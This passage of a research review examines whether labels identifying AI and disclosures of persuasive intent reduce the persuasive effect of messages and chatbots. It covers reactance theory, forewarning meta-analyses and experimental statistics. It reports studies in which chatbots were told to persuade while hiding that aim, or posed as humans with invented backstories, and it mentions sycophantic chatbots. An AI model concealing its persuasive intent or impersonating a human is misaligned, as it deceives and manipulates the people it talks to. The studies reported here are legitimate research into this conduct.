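Some evidence supports this reply. *Pushing Reactance Theory* (Zhou, Li and Dillard, 2025), which reports an online experiment on giving advice with 955 people, found that the sequence from freedom threat to reactance fitted the data better than its logical alternatives. *Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames* (Niesta Kayser, Graupmann and colleagues, 2016) asked students to evaluate a possible change to their study programme. The researchers described the change as a restriction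 to some students but not to others, and varied whether the wording stressed achieving something good or avoiding something bad. Reactance statistically accounted for the effect of the wording on agreement only when the change was described as a restriction.

The reply works better for some items than for others. Someone who calmly spots a persuasion tactic or feels insulted could agree that "the message tried to manipulate me". "The message tried to make a decision for me" is closer to what Brehm meant by a threat to freedom. A study that finds a rise in freedom threat should therefore report which items rose.

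Absolute scores matter too. Hachaturyan and colleagues showed 4,013 British adults an animated video about eating less sugar, using sunscreen or the causes of earthquakes. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means "disagree", average freedom threat was 1.46 after the earthquake video and between 2.20 and 2.34 after the three versions of the sugar video. The sugar video made people feel more threatened, but the average viewer still leaned towards disagreeing that it threatened their freedom. Because even the earthquake video scored above the minimum, a labelled message's score can be interpreted only by comparing it with a comparison group's score.

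### The steps of a sound test

A test of the driver's notice would go like this:

1. Ask everyone several questions about the congestion charge, scored from 0 (complete opposition) to 100 (complete support), and ask how much the issue matters to them.
2. Assign people at random to four groups. One group gets no persuasive message and chats with the bot about something unrelated. The other three groups have the persuasive chat with no label, with an AI-identity label, or with that label plus an intent disclosure.
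3. Ask everyone the same questions about the charge again, including the group that got no message.
4. Measure freedom threat, anger and counterarguing, and keep the three scores separate. Ask also whether people noticed an attempt to persuade them, trusted the information and approved of the method, and what they think of the campaign.
5. Compare the effect of each label among people who opposed the charge beforehand, people who were undecided and people who supported it.

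The chatbot should get the same instructions in all three persuasive chats and no information about the label, because it might otherwise adapt its arguments. Participants who see no label may still guess that they are talking to a machine, so the experimenter should ask them at the end whether they did.

Comparing the group that gets the unlabelled message with the group that gets no message shows whether the chatbot persuades anyone. If it doesn't, a label has no persuasive effect to reduce. Comparing the labelled and unlabelled groups shows the label's effect, and comparing the labelled group with the no-message group shows whether there was a boomerang effect.

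The chatbot experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used most of this design, but it lacked a no-message group and measured perceived manipulation instead of using the full freedom-threat scale.

### An invented example

Suppose people start at an average of 45 on the 100-point scale. Those who get no message still average 45 when they answer again, while those who have the unlabelled chat rise 12 points to 57.

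If people who see a label gain 6 points, the label has dampened the message by removing half of its persuasive effect, and the chatbot still helps the campaign. If they gain nothing, the label has cancelled the message. The campaign has wasted its money, but people are on average no further from its position than they would have been without the chat. Only the third outcome, a fall of 4 points to 41, is a boomerang. The headline "The label cut support by 12 points" would correctly describe the cancellation, but most readers would wrongly picture a backlash.

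These conclusions depend on how the group that got no message changed. If a newspaper publishes a favourable story about congestion charges during the study and that group rises by 3 points, the labelled group that gained nothing is 3 points below where it would have been without the chat, which is a boomerang. If unfavourable news instead pulls the no-message group down by 4 points, the labelled group that fell by 4 shows cancellation.

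We can't identify a cause from any of these numbers. Suppose the label that halved the effect left average freedom threat unchanged at 2.1 out of 5 and anger at 1.5, but raised counterarguing from 2.4 to 2.9. People would have scrutinised the message more without feeling any more pressured, which fits persuasion knowledge or closer attention to weak arguments. If freedom threat had instead risen to 2.9 and anger to 2.2, reactance would be the better explanation, even though people still moved towards the campaign's position.

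An average can also hide opposite reactions. A labeled message that seems to have no effect on average could leave opponents 8 points lower than if they had received no message, and an equal number of supporters 8 points higher. The comparison by prior position would reveal this. But opponents may dislike every version of a message, as with the Swiss climate posters, so a difference between the two groups is evidence for reactance only if adding the label changes opponents' responses more than supporters'.

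### How precise the comparison is

With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25 points, chance alone will make the group averages differ a little. The standard error of the difference between two groups is the standard deviation multiplied by the square root of 2/n, where n is the number of people per group:

25 × √(2/500) ≈ 1.58 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.1 points, on each side of the estimate. The 4-point boomerang would have an interval from −7.1 to −0.9, which excludes zero, so the experiment could barely detect it.

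Asking people's opinions before the chat makes the comparison more precise, because much of the variation in final opinions already existed. Suppose these earlier opinions account for 45% of the variation afterwards, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr assumed when planning their experiment. Adjusting for them leaves a standard deviation of 25 × √0.55, or about 18.5 points, which reduces the standard error to 1.17 and the margin to 2.3 points. Without the earlier measurement, a study would need about 900 people per group to be as precise. The assumption was approximately right, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr obtained a standard error of 1.23 with groups of about 500.

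Even so, small boomerang effects are hard to detect. A study that measures opinion beforehand needs roughly 1,350 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point boomerang. Comparisons by prior position are less precise. If half of each group opposed the charge and half supported it, the margin of error on the difference in the label's effect between opponents and supporters would be about 4.6 points, double the margin for the full sample. With a margin that wide, finding "no significant difference" between opponents and supporters would not show that they react alike.

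The same caution applies to the main result. Suppose people gain 12 points without a label and 11.5 with one. An ordinary significance test would find no reliable difference, but it would also find none in a study far too small to detect a large effect. Researchers can instead use an equivalence test to check whether the effect is smaller than a limit they chose in advance. They run two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the label lowers persuasion by more than the limit and the other to rule out that it raises persuasion by more than that. At the usual 5% level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the limits.

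Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set their limits at 3.7 points in either direction. With 500 people per group and opinion measured beforehand, the half-point difference has a 90% interval from −2.4 to 1.4, which falls within those limits. With 100 people per group and no earlier measurement, the interval runs from −6.3 to 5.3, so that study could not rule out that the label halves the chatbot's effect.

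How much an equivalence test shows depends on its limit. If a chatbot moves people 12 points, a label could remove almost a third of that effect under a limit of 3.7 points and still count as equivalent to no label. Researchers should therefore also report the smallest limit that their data support, which in the larger study is 2.4 points, or a fifth of the effect. To show that a label also arouses almost no reactance, they would need separate limits for freedom threat and anger, because an equivalence result for opinion does not cover either one.

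### Common errors

Some researchers ask people to rate a message and treat the ratings as measures of persuasion. But a voter may call a text robotic or badly written and still adopt its conclusion, or admire a well-made case without changing her mind. Questions about agreement can also be a poor measure of persuasion. Hachaturyan and colleagues asked viewers whether they agreed with what "the message" recommended, and each group answered about the video it had seen. Agreement averaged 3.79 out of 5 for the earthquake video and between 4.14 and 4.22 for the sugar videos. Those figures cannot show whether the sugar videos changed anyone's opinion about sugar, because the earthquake group gave no opinion about sugar for comparison.

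Leaving out the no-message group is a less serious error when everyone moves strongly towards the message, since ordinary drift is unlikely to explain a large gain. It is more serious when the labelled group ends up close to where it started. Sensenig and Brehm's result has this weakness, as would any claim of a boomerang effect based on only comparing two versions of a message.

The hardest error to avoid is treating a measured reaction as the proven cause of a change in opinion. Researchers often use mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of a label's effect passes through an intermediate step such as anger. But they randomly assign only the label, not the anger. Some people may be both irritable and hard to persuade, with neither trait causing the other. If the questions about anger come after the questions about the charge, people who have just reported low support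 may also report more anger to seem consistent. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked the questions in that order and accept that they cannot establish a causal chain.

Reversing the order creates another difficulty, because asking the driver whether the chatbot pressured her may suggest to her that it did, just before she gives her opinion. Researchers can randomise the order and check whether it affects the answers. Better still, they can change the suspected cause directly, for example by adding a sentence to half of the labels saying that the choice is entirely the reader's. The sentence should lower freedom threat and restore some of the message's persuasive effect if reactance was weakening it, but should make little difference if people were discounting the message because they distrust AI.

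## What warnings of persuasive intent did in experiments before AI

Psychologists ran experiments much like the test set out above long before AI disclosure rules existed. They warned some people that a message was about to try to change their minds, gave others the same message without a warning, and compared the two groups' opinions afterwards. These forewarning experiments are the closest older evidence on intent disclosures, but they are a weaker guide to AI-identity labels.

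### Petty and Cacioppo's students

In 1979 the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave college students a message in favour of a new university policy. Just before the message, some of the students read a warning that it was intended to persuade them. Some students believed the policy would take effect almost immediately, and others believed it would take effect in the distant future. Similar experiments used proposals such as a compulsory exam for final-year students, which matters much more to students who will have to take it.

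Reviewers express results like these as *d*, the difference between two groups' average opinions divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely opinions vary within a group. On the 100-point scale in the earlier example, where the standard deviation was 25, a *d* of 1 is 25 points. A negative *d* means that the warned group ended up further from the message's position than the comparison group.

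Wood and Quinn calculated *d* separately for the distant and imminent versions of the policy. The warning made little difference when the policy was distant (*d* = −0.17, with a 95% interval from −0.63 to 0.28). When the policy was imminent, *d* was −1.32, which would be 33 points on the 100-point scale. Only 41 students faced the imminent policy, so the true effect could easily be half that size, but the difference between the two results is too large to attribute to chance.

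In *La advertencia del intento persuasivo en contextos publicitarios*, a Spanish study of warnings in advertising, Briñol, Cárdaba and colleagues (2015) attribute the resistance to counterarguing. Students who knew that the message was meant to persuade them argued against it more strongly. The driver who would have to pay the congestion charge resembles the students who faced the policy soon, so an intent disclosure might affect her more than someone who never drives into the city. But for this experiment, Wood and Quinn had no comparison with students who got no message, so even a 33-point gap could mean that the warning weakened the message's effect, cancelled it or reversed it.

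Wood and Quinn classify the experiment inconsistently in their tables. They record it as a warning of intent in their main list, but as a warning of the message's topic and stance in their separate list of experiments on involvement. The main list is almost certainly right, because Briñol and colleagues also describe the warning as one of intent, and Wood and Quinn's count of five intent-only experiments is correct only if it includes this one.

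### The average effect of a warning

William Benoit published the first meta-analysis of forewarning in 1998. He combined 12 studies and found that warned people were harder to persuade, with an average correlation of 0.18 between warning and resistance (equivalent to a *d* of about 0.37). Wood and Quinn added more studies five years later and reached nearly the same figure, but the two reviews share studies, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

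| Comparison | Studies | Average *d* (95% interval) | Random-effects *d* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the message: warned people against unwarned people | 20 | 0.37 (0.28 to 0.46) | 0.43 (0.28 to 0.58) |
| After the message: warned people against unwarned people who got the same message | 17 | −0.38 (−0.48 to −0.28) | −0.42 (−0.63 to −0.22) |
| After the message: warned people against people who got neither warning nor message | 7 | 0.21 (0.06 to 0.37) | 0.23 (−0.15 to 0.61) |

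The middle row gives the effect of the warning itself. A *d* of −0.38 would be 9.5 points on the 100-point scale, and about 65% of unwarned people would end up closer to the message's position than the average warned person. Warned people were less persuaded in 14 of the 17 studies.

The bottom row suggests that the warning weakened the message's effect but did not reverse it. People who got both the warning and the message ended up on average about 5 points closer to the message's position than people who got neither.

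An experiment Fukada published in 1986 shows the pattern more clearly because it compared warned people with two other groups, with 31 people in each group. People warned of the intent to persuade were 0.54 standard deviations less persuaded than those who got the message without a warning, but 0.85 standard deviations more favourable than those who got neither. The message alone must therefore have moved people by roughly 1.4 standard deviations, and the warning removed about two-fifths of that.

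The result in the bottom row is less certain than its first interval suggests. The ordinary average in the table describes only these seven studies, whereas a random-effects average treats them as a sample of all the studies researchers might have run, so its interval widens when results disagree. Their results ranged widely, from −0.81 to 0.85, and the random-effects interval includes zero, so a warned message in a new setting might persuade nobody, or even backfire slightly. But the studies do rule out the idea that announcing an intent to persuade generally turns people against a message.

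Involvement changed the size of the effect much more reliably. Six experiments compared topics with more and less bearing on people's own lives. Warnings had an average effect of −0.92 on the involving topics and −0.01 on the others. Two of the six, which Chen and colleagues published in 1992, found very large effects on involving topics (−2.31 and −2.70) in groups of only 10 and 20 people. Without those two, the average for involving topics shrinks to about −0.6, but the difference between the two kinds of topic remains.

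The experiment closest to politics does not fit this pattern. In 1971 Dean, Austin and Watts gave people a message either about the election of a candidate they disliked, which was the involving topic, or about annual X-rays for tuberculosis. The warning reduced persuasion by 0.23 for the candidate and by 0.62 for the X-rays. With 22 people in each group the difference could be chance, and the topics differ in more than involvement. Another plausible explanation is that people may already resist a candidate they dislike so firmly that a warning adds little. If so, disclosing persuasive intent would affect committed opponents less than people who care about the issue and are still open to argument.

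### When people moved the other way

The message did boomerang in the same 1971 experiment. Warned people ended up 0.81 standard deviations further from the message's position than people who had received nothing, although that estimate is based on 22 warned participants.

In two 1977 experiments, Petty and Cacioppo produced boomerangs by asking students to write down their thoughts between the warning and the message. Compared with students who got neither warning nor message, the warned students moved away from the message's position by 0.74 in one experiment and 0.75 in the other, and both intervals exclude zero. In the smaller experiment, another group listed their thoughts about the topic without a warning. Wood and Quinn left this group out of their calculation, so their figure cannot separate the effect of the warning from the effect of thinking about an unwelcome proposal. No election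 law makes voters write down their thoughts before an advertisement plays, so a boomerang is unlikely to arise this way in a campaign.

Opinions also shifted before any message arrived, usually towards the position the message would argue for. In 20 studies that measured opinion after the warning alone, warned people had moved in that direction by an average of 0.37.

Wood and Quinn's explanation is that people would rather agree in advance than feel gullible later. The details fit this well. People moved by 0.71 when they expected an expert and not at all when they expected a peer. They moved by 0.88 when they learned that earlier audiences had found the message convincing, but by only 0.34 when the experimenter vouched for it. When the experimenter cancelled the message, most of the shift disappeared. A warning that gave the topic but not the side had no reliable effect, which suggests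 that people were agreeing with a position and not just moving to the middle of the scale.

The shift reversed on topics that people cared about. In three experiments, on subjects such as a rise in tuition fees, the warning alone moved people away from the coming appeal, with an average effect of −0.31. The interval, −0.61 to −0.02, barely excludes zero, and no single experiment excluded zero by itself. Two of the experiments also had people list their thoughts. The results are suggestive but weak evidence that announcing an argument can harden the views of people who care about the issue.

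The early agreement that follows a warning seems not to last. In 1965 McGuire and Millman warned people about messages on subjects such as how hard it would be to cure cancer. Before the message, the warned group leaned slightly towards it, by 0.24. Afterwards, the warned and unwarned groups had identical averages. An experiment on AI disclosure could therefore get very different answers if it asks people for their opinions after they read the notice but before the chatbot argues anything, rather than at the end.

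### Reactance or biased thinking?

If reactance causes the resistance, a warning of persuasive intent should have the largest effect, even when people don't think about the topic. The main rival explanation is biased thinking, in which a warning prompts people who care about an issue to rehearse their own side and look for flaws in the other. If that explanation is right, telling people the topic and stance should work at least as well as telling them the intent.

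After the message, the type of warning made almost no difference. The average effect was −0.45 for warnings of intent alone, −0.42 for warnings of topic and stance, and −0.39 for warnings of all three. Wood and Quinn treat this as evidence against reactance. The classification of the 1979 experiment is doubtful, but moving it would change each of the first two averages by only about 0.02.

The two experiments by Chen and colleagues matter much more, because both used warnings of topic and stance. Without them, the average effect of such warnings shrinks to about −0.23, half that of intent warnings. Chance could still explain this difference, but reactance theory predicts a difference of this kind, so the nearly equal published averages are weak evidence against the theory.

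When agreement was measured before the message, warnings that mentioned intent produced more of it than warnings that gave only the topic and stance (0.42 against 0.22), although reactance theory predicts less. But the experimenters also described the coming message as highly persuasive in seven of the eight studies that mentioned intent, and in only one of the eight that didn't. Since people agree in advance with messages they expect to find convincing, that description could explain the whole difference.

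Three experiments that kept people busy with an unrelated task between the warning and the message provide better evidence for biased thinking. Resistance in these experiments was not statistically distinguishable from zero (*d* = 0.20, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.50), as expected if resistance depends on having time to prepare objections. But all three used warnings of topic and stance, so they cannot show whether distraction would also reduce resistance after a warning of intent.

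Hass and Grady (1975), in *Temporal delay, type of forewarning, and resistance to influence*, compared the two kinds of warning. They told people the speaker's topic and position, the speaker's intent to persuade, or the topic alone, either ten minutes before the message or immediately before it. Warning people of the intent made them harder to persuade with or without the delay, while warning them of the topic and position did so only with the delay. Hass and Grady suggested that the two warnings might work through different mechanisms. Resistance that needs no time to prepare looks more like reactance than like rehearsed objections.

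This result matters for labels because a notice at the top of a chat window gives people a second or two. If the result holds generally, disclosing intent could increase resistance in that time, but a notice that only stated the topic, such as "This chat is about the congestion charge", could not. However, this is a single experiment, and Wood and Quinn list 38 warned people and 20 unwarned for one of its comparisons.

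Fukada's experiment also gives reactance some support, since people warned of the intent to persuade worried more about someone manipulating their opinions, at least before they received the message. But worry about manipulation is only a partial measure of perceived threat to freedom. Hardly any of the other experiments measured people's motives. Wood and Quinn, like the original researchers, had to infer them from people's opinions, and concede that the question of reactance needs new experiments.

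Warnings might also work by making the speaker less credible, without threatening readers' freedom or prompting them to look for flaws. Briñol and colleagues point out that people find a speaker less credible once they can tell that the speaker wants to convince them. Wood and Quinn's results point away from the idea that warnings merely make people read more carefully. They found no link between the strength of a message's arguments and the effect of the warning, though comparing different experiments in this way is a crude test.

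The experiments are good evidence that biased thinking explains why people resist messages after being warned of their topic and stance. Reactance may explain resistance after warnings of persuasive intent, the kind that matters for disclosure, but nobody had properly tested this by 2003.

### From the laboratory to an election

The studies behind the −0.38 average had 95 participants each on average, many of them students, so the effect may be a different size in a general electorate. Unpublished studies gave results similar to the published ones, which makes it less likely that the effect came from journals' preference for striking findings. Later experiments tended to find more resistance than earlier ones, so the size of the effect was not constant even in the laboratory.

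Almost everyone in these experiments faced a message they disagreed with, because Wood and Quinn selected studies on that basis. Campaigns also address undecided people, whom the experiments left out, and their own supporters. Four of the studies did warn people of a more extreme version of their own view, and these warnings had no reliable effect before the message arrived (*d* = −0.10, interval −0.45 to 0.26). That is mildly reassuring for campaigns worried about irritating their supporters, but the results don't show what happens after people hear the message.

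Researchers usually measured opinions soon after the message, so these experiments also provide little evidence about lasting effects. Wood and Quinn excluded the only set of measurements taken two weeks later because it was too little data. A voter who initially resists a chatbot's argument may still remember it on polling day but have forgotten the disclosure notice.

The experiments also used one warning and one message, whereas a voter could see the same disclosure notice dozens of times during a campaign. With repetition, voters might stop reacting to the notice, or they might react more strongly. The Duke students in Sensenig and Brehm's study reacted most strongly when they expected the pressure to continue, and repeated notices announcing persuasion could create that expectation. Forewarning research does not show which prediction is right.

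### Labels on advertisements

Advertising labels and "paid for by" lines are a more familiar form of warning. Fransen and colleagues note that people trust information from commercial sources less than information from other consumers. They also describe dismissing the source as easier than counterarguing, because it takes only one fact about the message. A sponsor's name provides that fact, so a voter who dislikes the party named can discount the advertisement without considering what it says or feeling pressured by it.

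Even so, learning that something is an advertisement does not always make it less persuasive. Briñol and colleagues showed 118 psychology students in Madrid six pictures of a girl running through a house and ending up in the kitchen with a yogurt. They told some students that the pictures were an advertisement for a new brand and others that they were a sequence of images in a study of how people understand stories. Some students saw the pictures in order and others saw them scrambled. All the students then rated the yogurt on four nine-point scales.

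Calling the pictures an advertisement had no overall effect on the ratings. But scrambled pictures made a *better* impression as an advertisement than as a story, apparently because students who could not follow them assumed that an advertiser must have meant something favourable. Since the overall effect was close to zero, the advertising label must have lowered ratings when the pictures were in order. Knowing that someone wants to persuade you can help you guess what a puzzling message means, and the guess may favour the sender. The students cared about advertising, since they were chosen for their interest in working in it, but few people hold firm opinions about a yogurt, and voters have more to defend when the subject is a tax or a candidate.

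The experiment suggests that a sponsorship label would add most to messages that tell a story. Fransen and colleagues report that people counterargue less with stories, because the intent to persuade is harder to see, and that revealing the intent can start them counterarguing again. Viewers can recognise a thirty-second attack advertisement as persuasion without a label, but they may not recognise a touching video about a bus driver's morning as persuasion unless it has one.

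A label can do this only if people read it. Laboratory experiments overstate the effect of all kinds of warnings because experimenters put the warning in front of participants and made sure they received the message that followed. Online, people skip much of what advertisers show them. Fransen and colleagues describe eye-tracking research in which web users avoided looking at banner advertisements, and people who don't look at a banner won't read the sponsor's name underneath it.

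Suppose a notice has the average effect from the forewarning experiments, −0.38, on viewers who read it and no effect on the rest. If one viewer in four reads it, the average effect across all viewers is about −0.1, or 2.4 points on the 100-point scale instead of 9.5. An experiment that made every participant read the notice would overstate its effect on this audience by a factor of four.

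## Naming the AI compared with announcing the intent to persuade

In the forewarning experiments, people learned that someone wanted to change their minds. Most AI disclosure rules require only a notice that a machine is involved. Researchers have tested both kinds of notice on AI-written messages and on chatbots. Labels that only disclose the use of AI have mostly left people's opinions on the issue unchanged. In the experiments closest to political campaigning, warning people that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them roughly halved its effect, but they still moved towards its position on average.

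### AI labels on written messages and images

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, on geoengineering, imported medicines, pay for college athletes or the liability of social media platforms. Some participants, chosen at random, read that an "expert AI model" had generated the message, others read that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest read nothing about the author. Everyone assigned to the same policy read the same message. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the messages in June 2024, and the researchers corrected the factual errors by hand. They chose policies that few people had strong opinions about, so that the messages would persuade.

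Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the participants who saw a label, 92.0% believed it, but it did not significantly affect how much their support changed. Support rose 0.11 points more among participants who saw the AI label than among those who saw no label (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96). Even at the lower end of that interval, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the message's effect. Support rose 1.04 points less among participants who saw the AI label than among those who believed a human expert had written the text, but that interval (−2.89 to 0.80) also includes zero.

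Without a label, only 31% of these readers thought AI had written the message, while 39% thought a human had and the rest were unsure. With the AI label, 94.6% thought AI had written it, so the label changed the beliefs of about 64% of readers. Even if the label's whole effect came from those readers, the worst case would be only about 2.7 points each.

The experiment is a weaker test of reactance than of distrust, because people with no firm opinion on geoengineering have little freedom to defend. The word "expert" may also have offset some suspicion of the AI. Of the five personal characteristics Gallegos and colleagues examined, only age produced an exception, with older participants moving about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human one. But a disclosure mandate would rarely replace a human expert's name with an AI label, so the comparison with no label is more relevant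 to policy.

People can rate a text as less accurate because it carries an AI label without changing their view of what it recommends. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, surveyed 3,861 British adults from a panel recruited by randomly sampling postal addresses. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a note that ChatGPT had generated the report. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 on a five-point scale and made people less interested in learning about the policy, but support for the policy did not change significantly. The label also did not have a larger effect when the article argued only one side, although readers who resent pressure should react most strongly to labelled advocacy.

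Labels on images have had a clearer effect. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labeling posts with AI-generated images lowered belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. Reactance isn't needed to explain this. A picture of a flooded street stops being evidence that the street flooded once the viewer learns that AI made it, whereas rainfall records cited in a written argument for flood defences are still evidence if AI wrote the argument.

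### Conversations with a supposed human

In conversation, too, the speaker's identity has often mattered less than one might expect. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 randomised experiments, in which AI and human communicators did not differ in their ability to change attitudes. Huang and Wang published the meta-analysis in 2023, so it contains little evidence on today's chatbots.

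In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) recruited 955 people who held a conspiracy theory or another belief that experts reject, and had GPT-4o argue against it. Half the participants expected to talk to an AI and half to "an expert", a word chosen to suggest a human without saying so. Confidence in the belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and about 5 for the other beliefs, and the description of the speaker made no significant difference.

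Boissin and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two statistical models predict the data. It favoured, by about 518,000 to one, a model that ignored the speaker's identity. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the other model had six extra terms, several of them about whether the chatbot wrote in a human-like tone, and the calculation penalised all six together. In the expert group, 21% of participants correctly suspected that their partner was an AI, 45% clearly wrote about their partner as a human, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

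A later experiment with a similar design found a substantial reduction. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) recruited American and British adults with negative views of COVID-19 vaccines. Participants debated Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 about a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed. Some knew they were talking to an AI. Others believed their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and the researchers supported this impression with invented backstories, delays and occasional spelling mistakes. A control group chatted with the AI about the fire department.

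Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 7.06 points in the group that knew they were talking to an AI and rose by 0.82 in the control group. In the group that believed their partner was human, it fell by 5.88 points more than in the group that knew. Knowing about the AI therefore dampened the conversation's effect by over two-fifths, but people who knew still moved well away from the conspiracy theory.

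Ballot and colleagues measured freedom threat, which few of these experiments did. Participants who knew about the AI felt somewhat more threatened (*d* = 0.26), although the researchers had expected an AI to seem less threatening than a person. Counterarguing did not differ significantly. The largest difference was in perceived neutrality, with participants rating the AI as less neutral than the supposed human (*d* = 0.52). In a mediation analysis, this difference accounted for 3.86 of the 5.88 points. Freedom threat accounted for only 0.75, with an interval that just included zero. If reactance contributed, it probably contributed less than doubts about the AI's neutrality.

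The size of the reduction is uncertain. Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human, which may have left the more trusting participants in that group. The topic may also matter, since someone who distrusts vaccines has more at stake than someone with a theory about the Kennedy assassination.

Ballot and colleagues compared telling people the truth with lying to them, while most mandates add a notice where there was none. If a campaign had been passing its chatbot off as a volunteer, a mandate could greatly reduce the chatbot's influence. The driver whose chat window looks like any other chatbot's would learn much less from the same notice.

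### One chatbot and three groups

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared no disclosure, a label identifying the chatbot as AI, and a disclosure of its intent to persuade in the same experiment. They ran it in the last week of July 2026, just before the EU's chatbot rule took effect, with 1,500 UK adults recruited to match the population on sex, age and party. Each participant gave an opinion on one of 60 policies, chatted with a bot that argued for it, and answered the same questions again. The policies covered 15 areas, with 27 leaning Conservative, 23 leaning Labour and 10 leaning neither way.

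The chatbot ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Its instructions in every conversation were to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that persuasion was its goal. Participants knew that a campaign promoting the policy was behind the conversation. They had to complete two rounds and could continue for up to six.

The control group saw an ordinary chat window. The second group first saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a statement that their partner was an AI chatbot, not a person. They had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the information throughout the chat. The third group saw the same card with added text that began, "Important: This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." Below this, they could read which position the chatbot would defend, what kinds of evidence it would use, and the wording of its instructions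 to hide its aim. Their banner repeated that the chatbot's task was to change their opinion.

Opinion moved 12.6 points towards the policy without a label, 13.1 points with the AI-identity label and 6.3 points with the intent disclosure. The two cards were otherwise identical, so the added information caused the drop from 13.1 to 6.3.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's equivalence test confirmed that the first two groups barely differed. After they adjusted for people's starting opinions and the policy, the gap was 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08, well within their 3.7-point limits. The data are hard to reconcile with a label that removed a quarter of the chatbot's effect, but they are compatible with one that removed a tenth. The test would still have passed with limits as narrow as about 2.1 points, a sixth of the effect.

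The other measures followed the same pattern.

| Outcome | AI label compared with no label | Intent disclosure compared with AI label alone |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion on the policy (0–100) | +0.06 | −6.83 |
| Warmth towards the chatbot (0–100) | +1.35 | −5.02 |
| Persuasion knowledge (1–7) | −0.14 | +0.71 |
| Perceived manipulation (1–7) | +0.05 | +0.62 |
| Counterarguing (1–7) | +0.15 | +0.49 |
| Anger (1–7) | +0.02 | +0.13 |

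The AI label had no statistically significant effect on any measure compared with no label. The intent disclosure significantly changed every measure except anger. It also led people to judge the campaign more harshly.

On average, participants in the intent group still moved towards the campaign's position, so there was no overall boomerang effect. Drift towards the middle of the scale could hardly explain this shift, because average opinion started near 50 in all three groups.

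### Why the AI label made so little difference

Participants in the chatbot experiment already knew they were talking to an AI. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked at the end, 98% of the control group and 99% of each labelled group said their partner had been an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of the control group falsely remembered seeing an AI label. Overlooking the label can't explain the result, since 97.8% of the people who saw only the AI label recalled it.

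The same seems to hold outside politics. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to talk to a chatbot about a real personal conflict, and the chatbot took their side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on what people thought of the chatbot or on whether they felt they were in the right.

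The written-message result needs a different explanation, because most readers of the unlabelled messages did not know that AI was involved. Readers who saw the label therefore learned something from it, but apparently did not count it against the argument. The messages were factual, and Gallegos and colleagues suggest that such arguments may persuade regardless of who wrote them. A label might weaken more personal appeals. A message about how the congestion charge had helped "my daughter's asthma" would be considerably less convincing if readers knew that an AI wrote it, because the daughter would not exist.

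The AI label did not make the chatbot seem more manipulative, which is the most useful result for understanding reactance. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's equivalence test ruled out an increase of more than 0.4 points on the seven-point scale. If people don't perceive more pressure when they see a label, reactance theory gives no reason to expect more resistance.

### Reactance or persuasion knowledge?

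The intent disclosure made people resist, and persuasion knowledge, or recognition of the persuasion attempt, explains most of the pattern. It changed more than any other reaction in the table, by about half a standard deviation. Counterarguing rose by 0.31 standard deviations, but anger rose by only 0.11. Average anger in every group was between 1.7 and 1.9 on a scale where 1 meant strong disagreement with statements such as "I felt irritated".

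The chats fit this too. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr searched them for phrases such as "not convinced" and "still think" and found at least one in 15.5% of conversations in the intent group, about double the share in the other two groups. People who used such phrases scored much higher on counterarguing than people who didn't, but only slightly higher on anger, so it seems many people argued back without getting angry.

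Reactance theory also predicts a stronger reaction from people who opposed the policy beforehand. Opponents were angrier and counterargued more than supporters in all the groups, but the disclosure did not significantly widen either gap. The estimated increase in anger was slightly larger among supporters. The estimated effect on counterarguing was larger among opponents, as predicted, but was too imprecise to establish a difference. Because these tests covered only anger and counterarguing, they do not directly show whether opponents' opinions were more resistant to the chatbot.

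The results still support a reasonable case for reactance. The intent group was 0.15 points angrier than the control group, which passes the usual threshold for significance, although Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had planned to compare the intent group with the AI-label group. The intent group also scored 0.64 points higher than the control group on counterarguing. A researcher who followed the intertwined model and averaged the two scales would report that reactance rose by about 0.4 points.

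A defender of this reading could add that the experiment was likely to miss anger. Participants rated their anger only after the conversation, and any irritation at the card might have faded over several polite exchanges. They had also already given their opinion on the policy. If rejecting the chatbot's position restored their freedom, they may have had little left to be angry about, as perhaps happened with the Duke students who did not dislike their bossy partner. Perceived manipulation also clearly rose, and it is one of the four items in Dillard and Shen's freedom-threat scale.

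These arguments leave reactance possible but don't favour it over persuasion knowledge, which predicts counterarguing equally well. Counterarguing would account for about four-fifths of the increase in the averaged score. The manipulation item is ambiguous because participants had just read that the chatbot had orders to conceal its aim, so those who agreed that it "tried to manipulate me" may have been doing little more than accurately reporting what the card said. Even so, the intent group's average was about 3.2 out of 7, below the midpoint.

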